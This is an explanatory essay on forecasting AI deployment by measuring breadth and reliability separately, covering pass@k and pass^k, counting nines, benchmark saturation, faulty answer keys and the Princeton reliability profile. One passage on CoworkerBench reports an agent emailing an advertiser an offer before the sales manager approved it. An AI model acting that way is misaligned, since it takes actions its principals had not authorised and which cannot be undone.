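# Breadth and reliability as separate measures in forecasting AI deployment

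## What breadth and reliability mean, and why one score hides both

Developers and outside evaluators measure artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks (exam questions, software bugs, customer requests) with a rule for marking each attempt a success or a failure. Evaluators usually report the share of attempts that succeed. Many of the systems they test are now agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things like send an email or change a file, as well as write an answer. Forecasters try to predict from the upward trend in benchmark scores when companies will hand a kind of work over to AI.

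A system can raise its score by doing more kinds of task or by succeeding more often at the kinds it can already do. These improvements affect its usefulness differently, especially when nobody is supervising it, and it is an open question whether they happen together.

Breadth is the share of relevant tasks that a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how often it succeeds when it repeats a given task under ordinary, varying conditions, such as on another day or with slightly different wording. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Most benchmarks report only the average success rate, which is the share of all attempts, across all tasks, that succeed.

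### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. System A always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. System B has a 60% chance of solving each task, independently on every run. Both average 60%, so a leaderboard would rank them equally.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Breadth | 60% | 100% |
| Reliability on the tasks within reach | 100% | 60% |
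| At least one success in three runs (pass@3) | 60% | 93.6% |
| Three successes in three runs (pass^3) | 60% | 21.6% |

The bottom rows use two measures common in the field. If a task has success rate p and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. As k increases, B's two figures move further apart (its pass^10 is 0.6%), while both of A's stay at 60%.

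A and B tie in the top row because the average success rate equals breadth times the average reliability on the tasks within reach, which is 0.6 × 1 for A and 1 × 0.6 for B. Many other pairs give the same product, so breadth and reliability can't be worked out from the score alone, and a rise from 60% to 70% could come from either factor or both. A single run of the benchmark doesn't distinguish A from B either, since A passes 60 tasks and B passes about 60. A second run does, because A passes the same 60 again, whereas B passes about 36 tasks in both runs, 48 in only one and 16 in neither.

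In unattended use, the system's output takes effect without a person checking it first. In supervised use, a person reviews the output or can step in before it does harm. If the owner knows which 60 tasks A can do, they can leave it unattended on all of them. They can't leave B unattended on any task, because it fails two times in five on every task and gets three runs in a row right only 22% of the time.

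The ranking reverses if a supervisor can quickly spot bad answers and send them back. B then completes all 100 tasks, averaging 1.7 attempts on each, while A still completes only 60, however many times it tries. A buyer who plans to check the work should therefore prefer B, and one who doesn't should prefer A, but both systems get the same benchmark score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), attributes the wide adoption of AI coding assistants to the fact that programmers review the code before it takes effect, which makes imperfect reliability tolerable.

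The flip depends on checking being easy and on mistakes doing no damage before the check. In office work, mistakes often do damage first. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 everyday office tasks, each set in a simulated working day and attempted three times. In one task the agent was the programming director of a television station, rearranging the schedule around a network broadcast. The best agent tested, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, did everything right on one of its three days. On the other two it emailed an advertiser an offer of a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and a retry could do little to fix that once the advertiser had read the email. On one of those two days, the agent then tried to withdraw the offer.

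That agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. With the same average, a system like A would have scored about 68% on both measures, and a system like B about 97% and 32%, so the real agent is a mixture of the two. It solved about a third of the tasks on some runs but not others. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which removes the easiest tasks and probably widens the gap between the two measures. Three runs are also a small sample. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten will solve it three times in a row 73% of the time, so the real agent would presumably fail some of the tasks in the 50% on a later run.

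The pattern also holds at lower success rates. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running a Sonnet model tried 87 tasks five times each and succeeded on 19.3% of its attempts. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those all five times.

### Range, depth and the missing axis

In the best-known attempt to score range and quality separately, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid for placing systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. One axis is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and it is divided into narrow and general. The other axis is performance, or depth, which runs from "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles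 of skilled adults to "Superhuman". On this grid, the Go program AlphaGo was in the 99th-percentile row but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging.

Generality is close to breadth, but performance differs from reliability, although people easily confuse the two. A percentile ranks a system's work against people's work and doesn't measure how often the system gets it right. For example, a translation program might beat nine translators in ten on a typical page and still drop a "not" from one page in fifty. Morris and colleagues recognized this problem when they answered the claim that the language models of 2023 already amounted to AGI. They replied that a model that can write code but "is not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. But they treated reliability as part of performance and didn't give it its own scale.

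*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to a generality axis with only two options, narrow and general. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes graded levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are.

Saying that a system "masters" a task requires a success-rate threshold, and the choice of threshold connects breadth to reliability. A curve can show this by plotting the share of tasks on which a system succeeds at least 1% of the time, at least 50%, at least 99%, and so on. A's curve is flat at 60%. B's stays at 100% until the threshold passes 60%, then drops to zero. The area under each curve is the system's average success rate, which is 60% for both, so the two tie. Breadth is the curve's height at the far left. Unattended use depends on its height at the required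 reliability, which is the success rate above which unattended use is worth more than the alternative. That point is usually far to the right.

### Counting in nines

Percentages are a poor guide to reliability near 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score but removes nine-tenths of the failures. Engineers therefore count in nines, where each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so System B, at 60%, has about 0.4 nines. A firm that runs a task 1,000 times a day has 100 failures a day at one nine and one at three.

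Google began its self-driving project about four years before the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that set off the deep-learning boom. Yet by 2022, language and image models had advanced much further, while deadlines for self-driving cars had repeatedly slipped. One explanation offered that year was that benchmarks reward average performance, whereas a car has to match people's worst-case performance. A rough calculation supported this. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so if they make 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. That is ten nines of reliability (99.99999999%). The best models at reading handwritten digits, an easy test, had about three nines, and an unusually careful effort to control a language model's output had reached 99.997%, or about four and a half.

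The 100 decisions are a guess, and each factor of ten in the guess moves the answer by one nine. Counting only deaths also flatters the human, who makes many mistakes that kill nobody. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), uses a figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles. On the same assumption that still comes to between seven and eight nines, so the gap in 2022 was real even on the gentler count. ("Worst case" is a loose name for it. Ten nines is still an average, only over billions of decisions instead of the 10,000 images in the digit test.)

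Andrej Karpathy, Patel's guest in that interview, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He described progress as "a march of nines" and said "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. After a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, Karpathy thought the product was very close. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, with more to go. He expects a wide gap between demonstration and product wherever the consequences of failure are severe, which he says includes serious software as well as cars.

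Taken literally, this gives a forecasting rule. If each nine takes a constant time T, the failure rate after time t is 10^(−t/T) of its starting value, and two or three nines in five years puts T between 20 and 30 months. But Karpathy was describing work, not time, and if effort doubles each year, each nine takes less time than the last. His evidence is also one engineer's memory of one product. In *New Paper*, a post accompanying the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI agents to follow the same pattern, with the step from 90% to 99% about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They present this as an expectation still to be tested.

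### Two senses of "reliable"

People use "reliable" to mean either that a system has a high success rate or that it fails on the same things each time, so users can tell in advance what it will get wrong. A system can have either property without the other. One that fails every task on every run is completely predictable but useless, while one that is right 99.9% of the time may make its few errors at random, so users can't tell in advance where they will occur.

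Rabanser and colleagues focus mainly on how a system fails, which they treat as a matter of reliability, and less on how often it fails, which they treat as a matter of accuracy. They score consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety separately from average accuracy. "Reliability profile" is a better name for these four properties together, which leaves "reliability" for the success rate on a repeated task.

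Predictable failure can partly make up for a low success rate. Once the owner knows which 40 tasks A can't do, he can send them to a person, and A will succeed at all the rest. He can't divide B's work this way unless B can flag its own doubtful answers. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers some evidence that the two kinds of failure have different causes. Across three runs of each task, agents' sequences of tool use varied more on tasks with mixed results than on tasks they always failed. This fits the paper's interpretation that consistent failure reflects missing capability and mixed results reflect missing reliability. But three runs separate the two only crudely, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all three runs about half the time, and the task will then seem beyond its ability.

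### Two hypotheses about the trend

One hypothesis is that reliability follows breadth after a delay. A model manages some task occasionally, its successors usually manage it, and later ones almost always do. If the delay is steady, anyone who can forecast breadth can forecast unattended use by adding the delay. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reports their time horizons, offers support for this. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That is a large extrapolation, since 80% is still below one nine (90%), and METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most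 of them very short.

Patel also suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and that newer models already have these abilities, so the next fields should go faster. Karpathy was not sure how much of this newer models really provide without further work.

The rival hypothesis is that reliability changes independently and needs its own forecast. Arachne's June 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, consists overwhelmingly of average success rates. Its smooth rise is therefore weak evidence for or against improvement in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that poor reliability will keep blocking deployment unless developers work on it separately. They say they could be wrong if accuracy rises so high that the pattern of the few remaining failures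 stops mattering. For high-stakes, unattended work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

Part of this disagreement is about words. METR's horizons track a success rate, while the Princeton scores exclude it by design, so one measure can stay flat while the other rises steeply, and both can be correct. A fair test of the hypotheses has to run successive models on the same tasks and measure the time between the first occasional success and the required reliability. If that time is about the same across kinds of work, the trend in breadth is enough to forecast when AI can be used unattended. If it varies widely, or grows with each additional nine of reliability, a forecast based on breadth alone will be too early, and breadth can't be used to calculate by how much.

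## How breadth is measured, and what saturated benchmarks leave out

Forecasters need a measure of breadth to date a system's first occasional success, so that they can time the gap between it and dependable success. They use scores on fixed benchmarks, indices that combine many benchmarks, and estimates of the share of people's work that AI can do or already does. These measures define "can do" differently, so the same model can look almost finished on one and less than halfway there on another.

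### Scores on fixed benchmarks

On a fixed benchmark, a system is counted as able to do a task if its answer matches the answer key or its code passes a set of tests. Systems usually get one attempt per task. Anyone can run the same benchmark on next year's model, so the scores are good for tracking progress until the benchmark saturates, which happens when scores are so near the maximum that they no longer distinguish systems.

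Benchmarks now saturate quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the figure to 98%.

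Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, is also saturating, but more slowly. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable 5.2 had access to tools, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

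Even on a fixed benchmark, what a model "can do" can depend on the software that connects it to the test. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* adds in its headline that the same model was near-perfect with a custom adapter, so whether Astra can do the remaining third of the benchmark apparently depends on how it is connected.

### One scale for many benchmarks

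Since no single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over several years, Epoch joins them together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and a model gets a higher number for doing better on harder benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. With a slope a, which also differs between benchmarks, the expected score is

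score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 0.1 per index point, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 95% when its capability is 30 points higher, 99% when it is 46 points higher, and 99.9% when it is 69 points higher. Epoch AI points out that on a steeper curve, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot and the benchmark saturates sooner.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting series to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. But an index value doesn't correspond to any particular task, so on its own it doesn't show what a model can do. Epoch can only convert it back into an expected score on each benchmark, which is again an average success rate.

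The formula also assumes that above 90%, each further nine of reliability takes the same number of additional points, about 23 in the example. If the curve were right all the way up, a steady rise in the index would bring nines at a steady rate, much as Karpathy describes, and reliability would need no separate forecast. But few benchmarks can measure the difference between 99% and 99.9%, so the top of the curve is mostly extrapolation.

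### Shares of ordinary work

Exam questions cover only a narrow sample of what people do for a living, so in 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as emailing a reply to a dissatisfied customer. The score compares the model's output with an industry expert's, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. A model "can do" a task if it does at least as well as the expert. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, matched or beat the expert on 13.7% of the tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

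Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses the 220 public tasks differently in its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. It gives each model web access and a command line, then uses blind comparisons between pairs of outputs to assign Elo ratings, as in chess. On the leaderboard's second version, GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of their head-to-head comparisons. The ratings show which model does better work, but not whether either model's work is good enough to use. The firm also runs a stricter test on professional documents, GDP.pdf, in which Astra met every criterion on only 31% of its attempts (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

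In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to measure "good enough to use". They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each job involves, and kept tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which excludes purely physical work. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, gave each example to five of 41 models, and had people with experience of the job rate every response from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the response without edits as just sufficient, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

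Models scored at least 7 (barely acceptable) on 60.0% of responses, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 (better than a typical worker) on 27.0%. The share of work that AI "can do" therefore more than doubles when the standard drops from 9 to 7.

The success rate a forecaster requires matters even more. In mid-2024, the best models had a 60% chance of producing acceptable work on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Through the third quarter of 2025, when the data end, they never reached an 80% chance on tasks longer than about five minutes. Success falls by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks become ten times longer, so a modest rise in the required success rate rules out most of the longer tasks.

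Progress was steady over those 15 months, with success on the hour-and-a-half tasks rising from 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years and project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down. Even so, cutting failures tenfold, such as by going from 90% to 99% success, takes 3.3 halvings, or seven to nine years at a constant pace. The logistic curve behind their projection reaches a tenfold cut sooner, but they warn that a different curve could give materially different dates for success rates near 100%.

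Their results mix breadth and reliability, as a benchmark score does. Five responses to each of 12,078 examples make 60,390, which matches the study's total of just over 60,000 ratings, so each model evidently tried each example once. The prompts also contained all the information needed, so the models didn't have to search files or ask a colleague for it.

Anthropic's estimates start from a much looser test. Its March 2026 labour-market study used 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of a task. A model can pass this test even if a person has to correct half its work. By these ratings, AI could in theory help with 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations.

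Anthropic then measured what it calls observed exposure. This measure counts a task as covered if it appears often enough in people's work with Claude, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which the person works alongside the model. Coverage was only 33% in computer and mathematical occupations.

In the June 2026 report of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, about 9,700 users estimated the share of their work tasks that AI could do "entirely on its own" today (Anthropic, 2026). Their estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure for their occupation and lower than the theoretical figure. Because they used Claude regularly and about 30% of them had computing jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, they probably know better than most people what the model can do, but they may also be more enthusiastic about it.

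### What a nearly full score leaves out

A score near 100% limits how low reliability can be, because the score is breadth times reliability. With a score of 97.6%, neither can be below 97.6%. If the marking is sound, Astra therefore averages at least 1.6 nines of reliability on the Tier 4 problems it can solve. But the difference between two nines and four, which can decide whether unattended use is worthwhile, lies in the last percentage point or so of the score, where benchmarks are least trustworthy.

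Scores stop short of 100% partly because some answer keys are wrong, so even a perfect model would lose points. Once evaluators know this, they tend to attribute all the remaining errors to the key, including the model's real mistakes, and move on to a harder benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether this was justified. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks, gave the questions to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. Then they corrected wrong answers and removed bad questions, such as one that described ten stalls of cows and later referred to "the twenty stalls".

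Researchers took 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, removed 26 and corrected one. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so roughly half of the apparent errors came from the benchmark. On SVAMP, another set of simple maths problems, errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On the Winograd set, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, they fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Most models failed a Winograd question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, "it" ends up full of ink, and the model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee.

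The best model tested, OpenAI's o1 at high effort, made no errors on ten of the fifteen cleaned benchmarks. It got 5 of the 195 Winograd questions wrong, though developers were already testing such models on doctoral-level science.

Some of the failures followed a pattern. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had already come out exact. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classes of 66 students, it correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20% of the time. The mistake would hardly affect a score on general arithmetic, but someone whose work consisted of such problems would run into it that often.

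All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts don't tell us how many errors the models of late 2026 make, though presumably they make fewer. Comparisons between the models are more useful. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, GPT-4o's average error rate was about 2.4%, and GPT-4o mini's was 6.9%. This supports the view that reliability improves with capability. But o3-mini, one of the newest models tested, got only 2 of 268 high-school maths questions wrong and then failed 35 of 164 questions in a reading-comprehension set on which o1 failed five. Its small size may explain the result, but a buyer who had seen only its maths scores would not have expected it.

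Faulty marking has also affected newer benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, and a model solves one if its fix passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate problem to remove the unfair ones. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

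Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. By the audit's figures, about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a model that did everything right but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score no higher than about 84%. A score of 80.9% was already close to that limit, which could be lower because the audit covered only part of the benchmark.

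A second problem, which pushed scores up, was that models had seen some of the public bugs and fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software release that introduced a parameter the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. Running the benchmark more often would not correct for this, because a model that remembers a fix can give it every time and will then look reliable on work it might fail if the bug were new.

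OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

Even with correct marking, a benchmark can be too small to measure high reliability. The cleaned GSM8K set has 274 questions. A model that fails one such question in a thousand has a 76% chance of a perfect score, and a model that fails one in a hundred has a 6% chance. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model is at least 99% reliable, but it can't distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%.

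The way developers count successes can hide failures too. If a task counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, a model with a 10% chance on each try will solve it 65% of the time in ten tries and 88% of the time in twenty. This method is a fair measure of breadth, and in mathematics breadth may be all that matters, because people can check a proof and ignore the failed attempts. QbitAI counted this way, across all models and all their attempts, when it reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. For office work, this method gives agents far too much credit, as the best agent's uneven runs on *CoworkerBench* showed.

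### Did breadth predict where people would use AI?

Even so, there is good evidence that breadth measures correctly predicted which tasks people would use AI for. Across four Economic Index reports, Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. Tasks they thought a language model could speed up on its own made up 68% of use, and tasks they had ruled out made up 3%. The ratings reflect models of early 2023, so they were a forecast of this use.

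Of the tasks people gave to Claude, 97% were rated feasible. A high figure was to be expected, because computing tasks make up between a third and a half of Claude use and nearly all of them are rated feasible. Within computing, tasks picked at random would have scored almost as high. To predict deployment, a forecaster also needs to know how many feasible tasks people will hand over, which the 97% doesn't measure. In computer and mathematical jobs, coverage of 33% against a theoretical 94% suggests they hand over about a third. One task with the top feasibility rating, authorising drug refills for pharmacies, didn't appear in the Claude data at all.

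Poor reliability is only one possible cause of the gap. Anthropic also lists legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to verify the result. Since the data cover only Claude, people may also be doing some of the missing tasks with other companies' models.

In the January report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier work. PPC Land noted that three months of further data hardly changed the 49% figure. However, The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. So people were spreading their use over more tasks, mostly within jobs where Claude was already established. Three months is a short time, so the pause may not last.

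The January report also shows how much a count of tasks can miss. Anthropic weighted each task by how often Claude succeeded at it and how much of the working day it takes up. Occupations in which Claude was used for nearly every task mostly scored lower on this measure than on the task count. Data entry clerks scored higher, even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because it does well at reading and entering data, which fills most of their day. Allowing for failures in the same way lowered Anthropic's forecast of AI's contribution to productivity growth from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

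These success rates come from Claude's own assessment of the transcripts, which Anthropic considers right in direction but not exact. They were 67% on Claude.ai and 49% for businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its API. The two rates are hard to compare, because the business data contain single exchanges cut out of longer sessions, while Claude.ai users can correct the model and try again. About three-quarters of the business use was automated, compared with less than half on Claude.ai. Businesses therefore automated more despite a lower measured success rate, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that low reliability holds back automation.

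"Automated" here means that someone handed over a task with little or no discussion, not that the result took effect unchecked. In the June data, the median session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office tasks), but a single prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. That is a large change in how people delegate, but the usage data can't show how many users read the post before publishing it.

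## How reliability is measured and how fast it has improved

Evaluators measure reliability by running the same tasks several times. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. They had customer service in mind, where a company handles many similar requests and every customer needs the right result.

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs at a task succeeds on eight runs in a row 43% of the time (0.9^8). Its pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight runs, is 99.999999%.

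### Repeating the same conversation

In τ-bench, the agent works for an imaginary shop or airline. It has a policy document to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. Another language model plays the customer. In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

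Every run starts from the same database and the same instructions to the customer, so only the conversation varies. The grading is also slightly lenient, because an agent that breaks the shop's policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it can still pass if the database ends in the right state.

To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run a task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

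pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), again averaged over tasks.

GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded on about 61% of its runs at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With the same average, System A's all-or-nothing pattern would have given a pass^8 of 61%, and System B's equal chance on every task would have given 2%. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and many others only occasionally.

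When success rates differ between tasks, pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power k, because p^k is a convex function of p, the success rate on a single task. An agent with an average success rate of 90% therefore has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, and finding where it falls in that range requires repeated runs.

### Twelve measures of how agents fail

Pass^k on identical tasks doesn't measure whether an agent can handle a reworded request or a broken tool, or whether it can tell when it has made a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability profile to cover these too. They based its four dimensions on qualities that engineers test for in fields where failures can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making.

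The final version of their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from spring 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the study does not include the more recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The study tested each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The other is the airline half of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because a later check found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, the answer key for some of those 24 required the agent to cancel flights against the policy.

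The team ran every task five times under normal conditions. It then had GPT-4o write five versions of each task's instructions as a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations and small mistakes. In another condition, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout. In a separate condition, the team changed the data format, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

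| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average spread in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
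| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success got a higher confidence rating than a random failure |
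| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

To calculate calibration, the team sorts runs into groups with similar confidence ratings. If group b contains n_b of the N runs, with average confidence c_b and success rate y_b, the score is

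calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

An agent that always claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time scores 0.65 on calibration. One that always claims 70% and is right 70% of the time scores a perfect 1, but its owner can't use its ratings to decide which answers to check, because they are all the same. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

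The robustness scores are ratios. If an agent gets 80% of tasks right as written and 60% when someone rewords them, its prompt robustness is 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one number, using the Brier score for predictability. This number is better called a profile score than a reliability score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get a good average.

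Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for AI agents, because the range of requests and conditions is open-ended and people don't agree on what counts as a failure. They offer their metrics as a working substitute, so a profile score of 0.85 doesn't mean that an agent succeeds 85% of the time.

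### Small gains overall, with large differences between dimensions

Over the two years, accuracy rose steeply, but the profile score rose much less. Rabanser and colleagues report moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists scores for two pairs of older and newer models.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA profile score | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench profile score |
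|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Between the two Pro models, failures on GAIA halved, but the profile score's distance from 1 shrank by only about a fifth. The Flash results are less discouraging. On τ-bench, both failures and the profile score's distance from 1 roughly halved in 13 months. On GAIA, the newer Flash model scored 0.10 higher than the older one, so "barely any" understates the improvement.

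Other companies' models did worse on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but had no better profile scores on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of the difference comes from consistency, which was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, while an agent searching the web can take a different route every time.

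The profile score's scale makes progress look smaller than it is. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but still had a profile score of 0.69. That is only 0.31 below a perfect score, and the Flash models covered about a third of that distance in a year. It is therefore misleading to compare a rise of ten points in accuracy with a rise of 0.10 in the profile score. The τ-bench results are also imprecise, because each of the 26 tasks is worth nearly four points of accuracy.

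Consistency remained weak. Outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The study's February draft reported 30% to 75%, using a formula that mistakenly scored any task with mixed results as 0, even one that succeeded in four of five runs. The corrected formula scores a task 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do.

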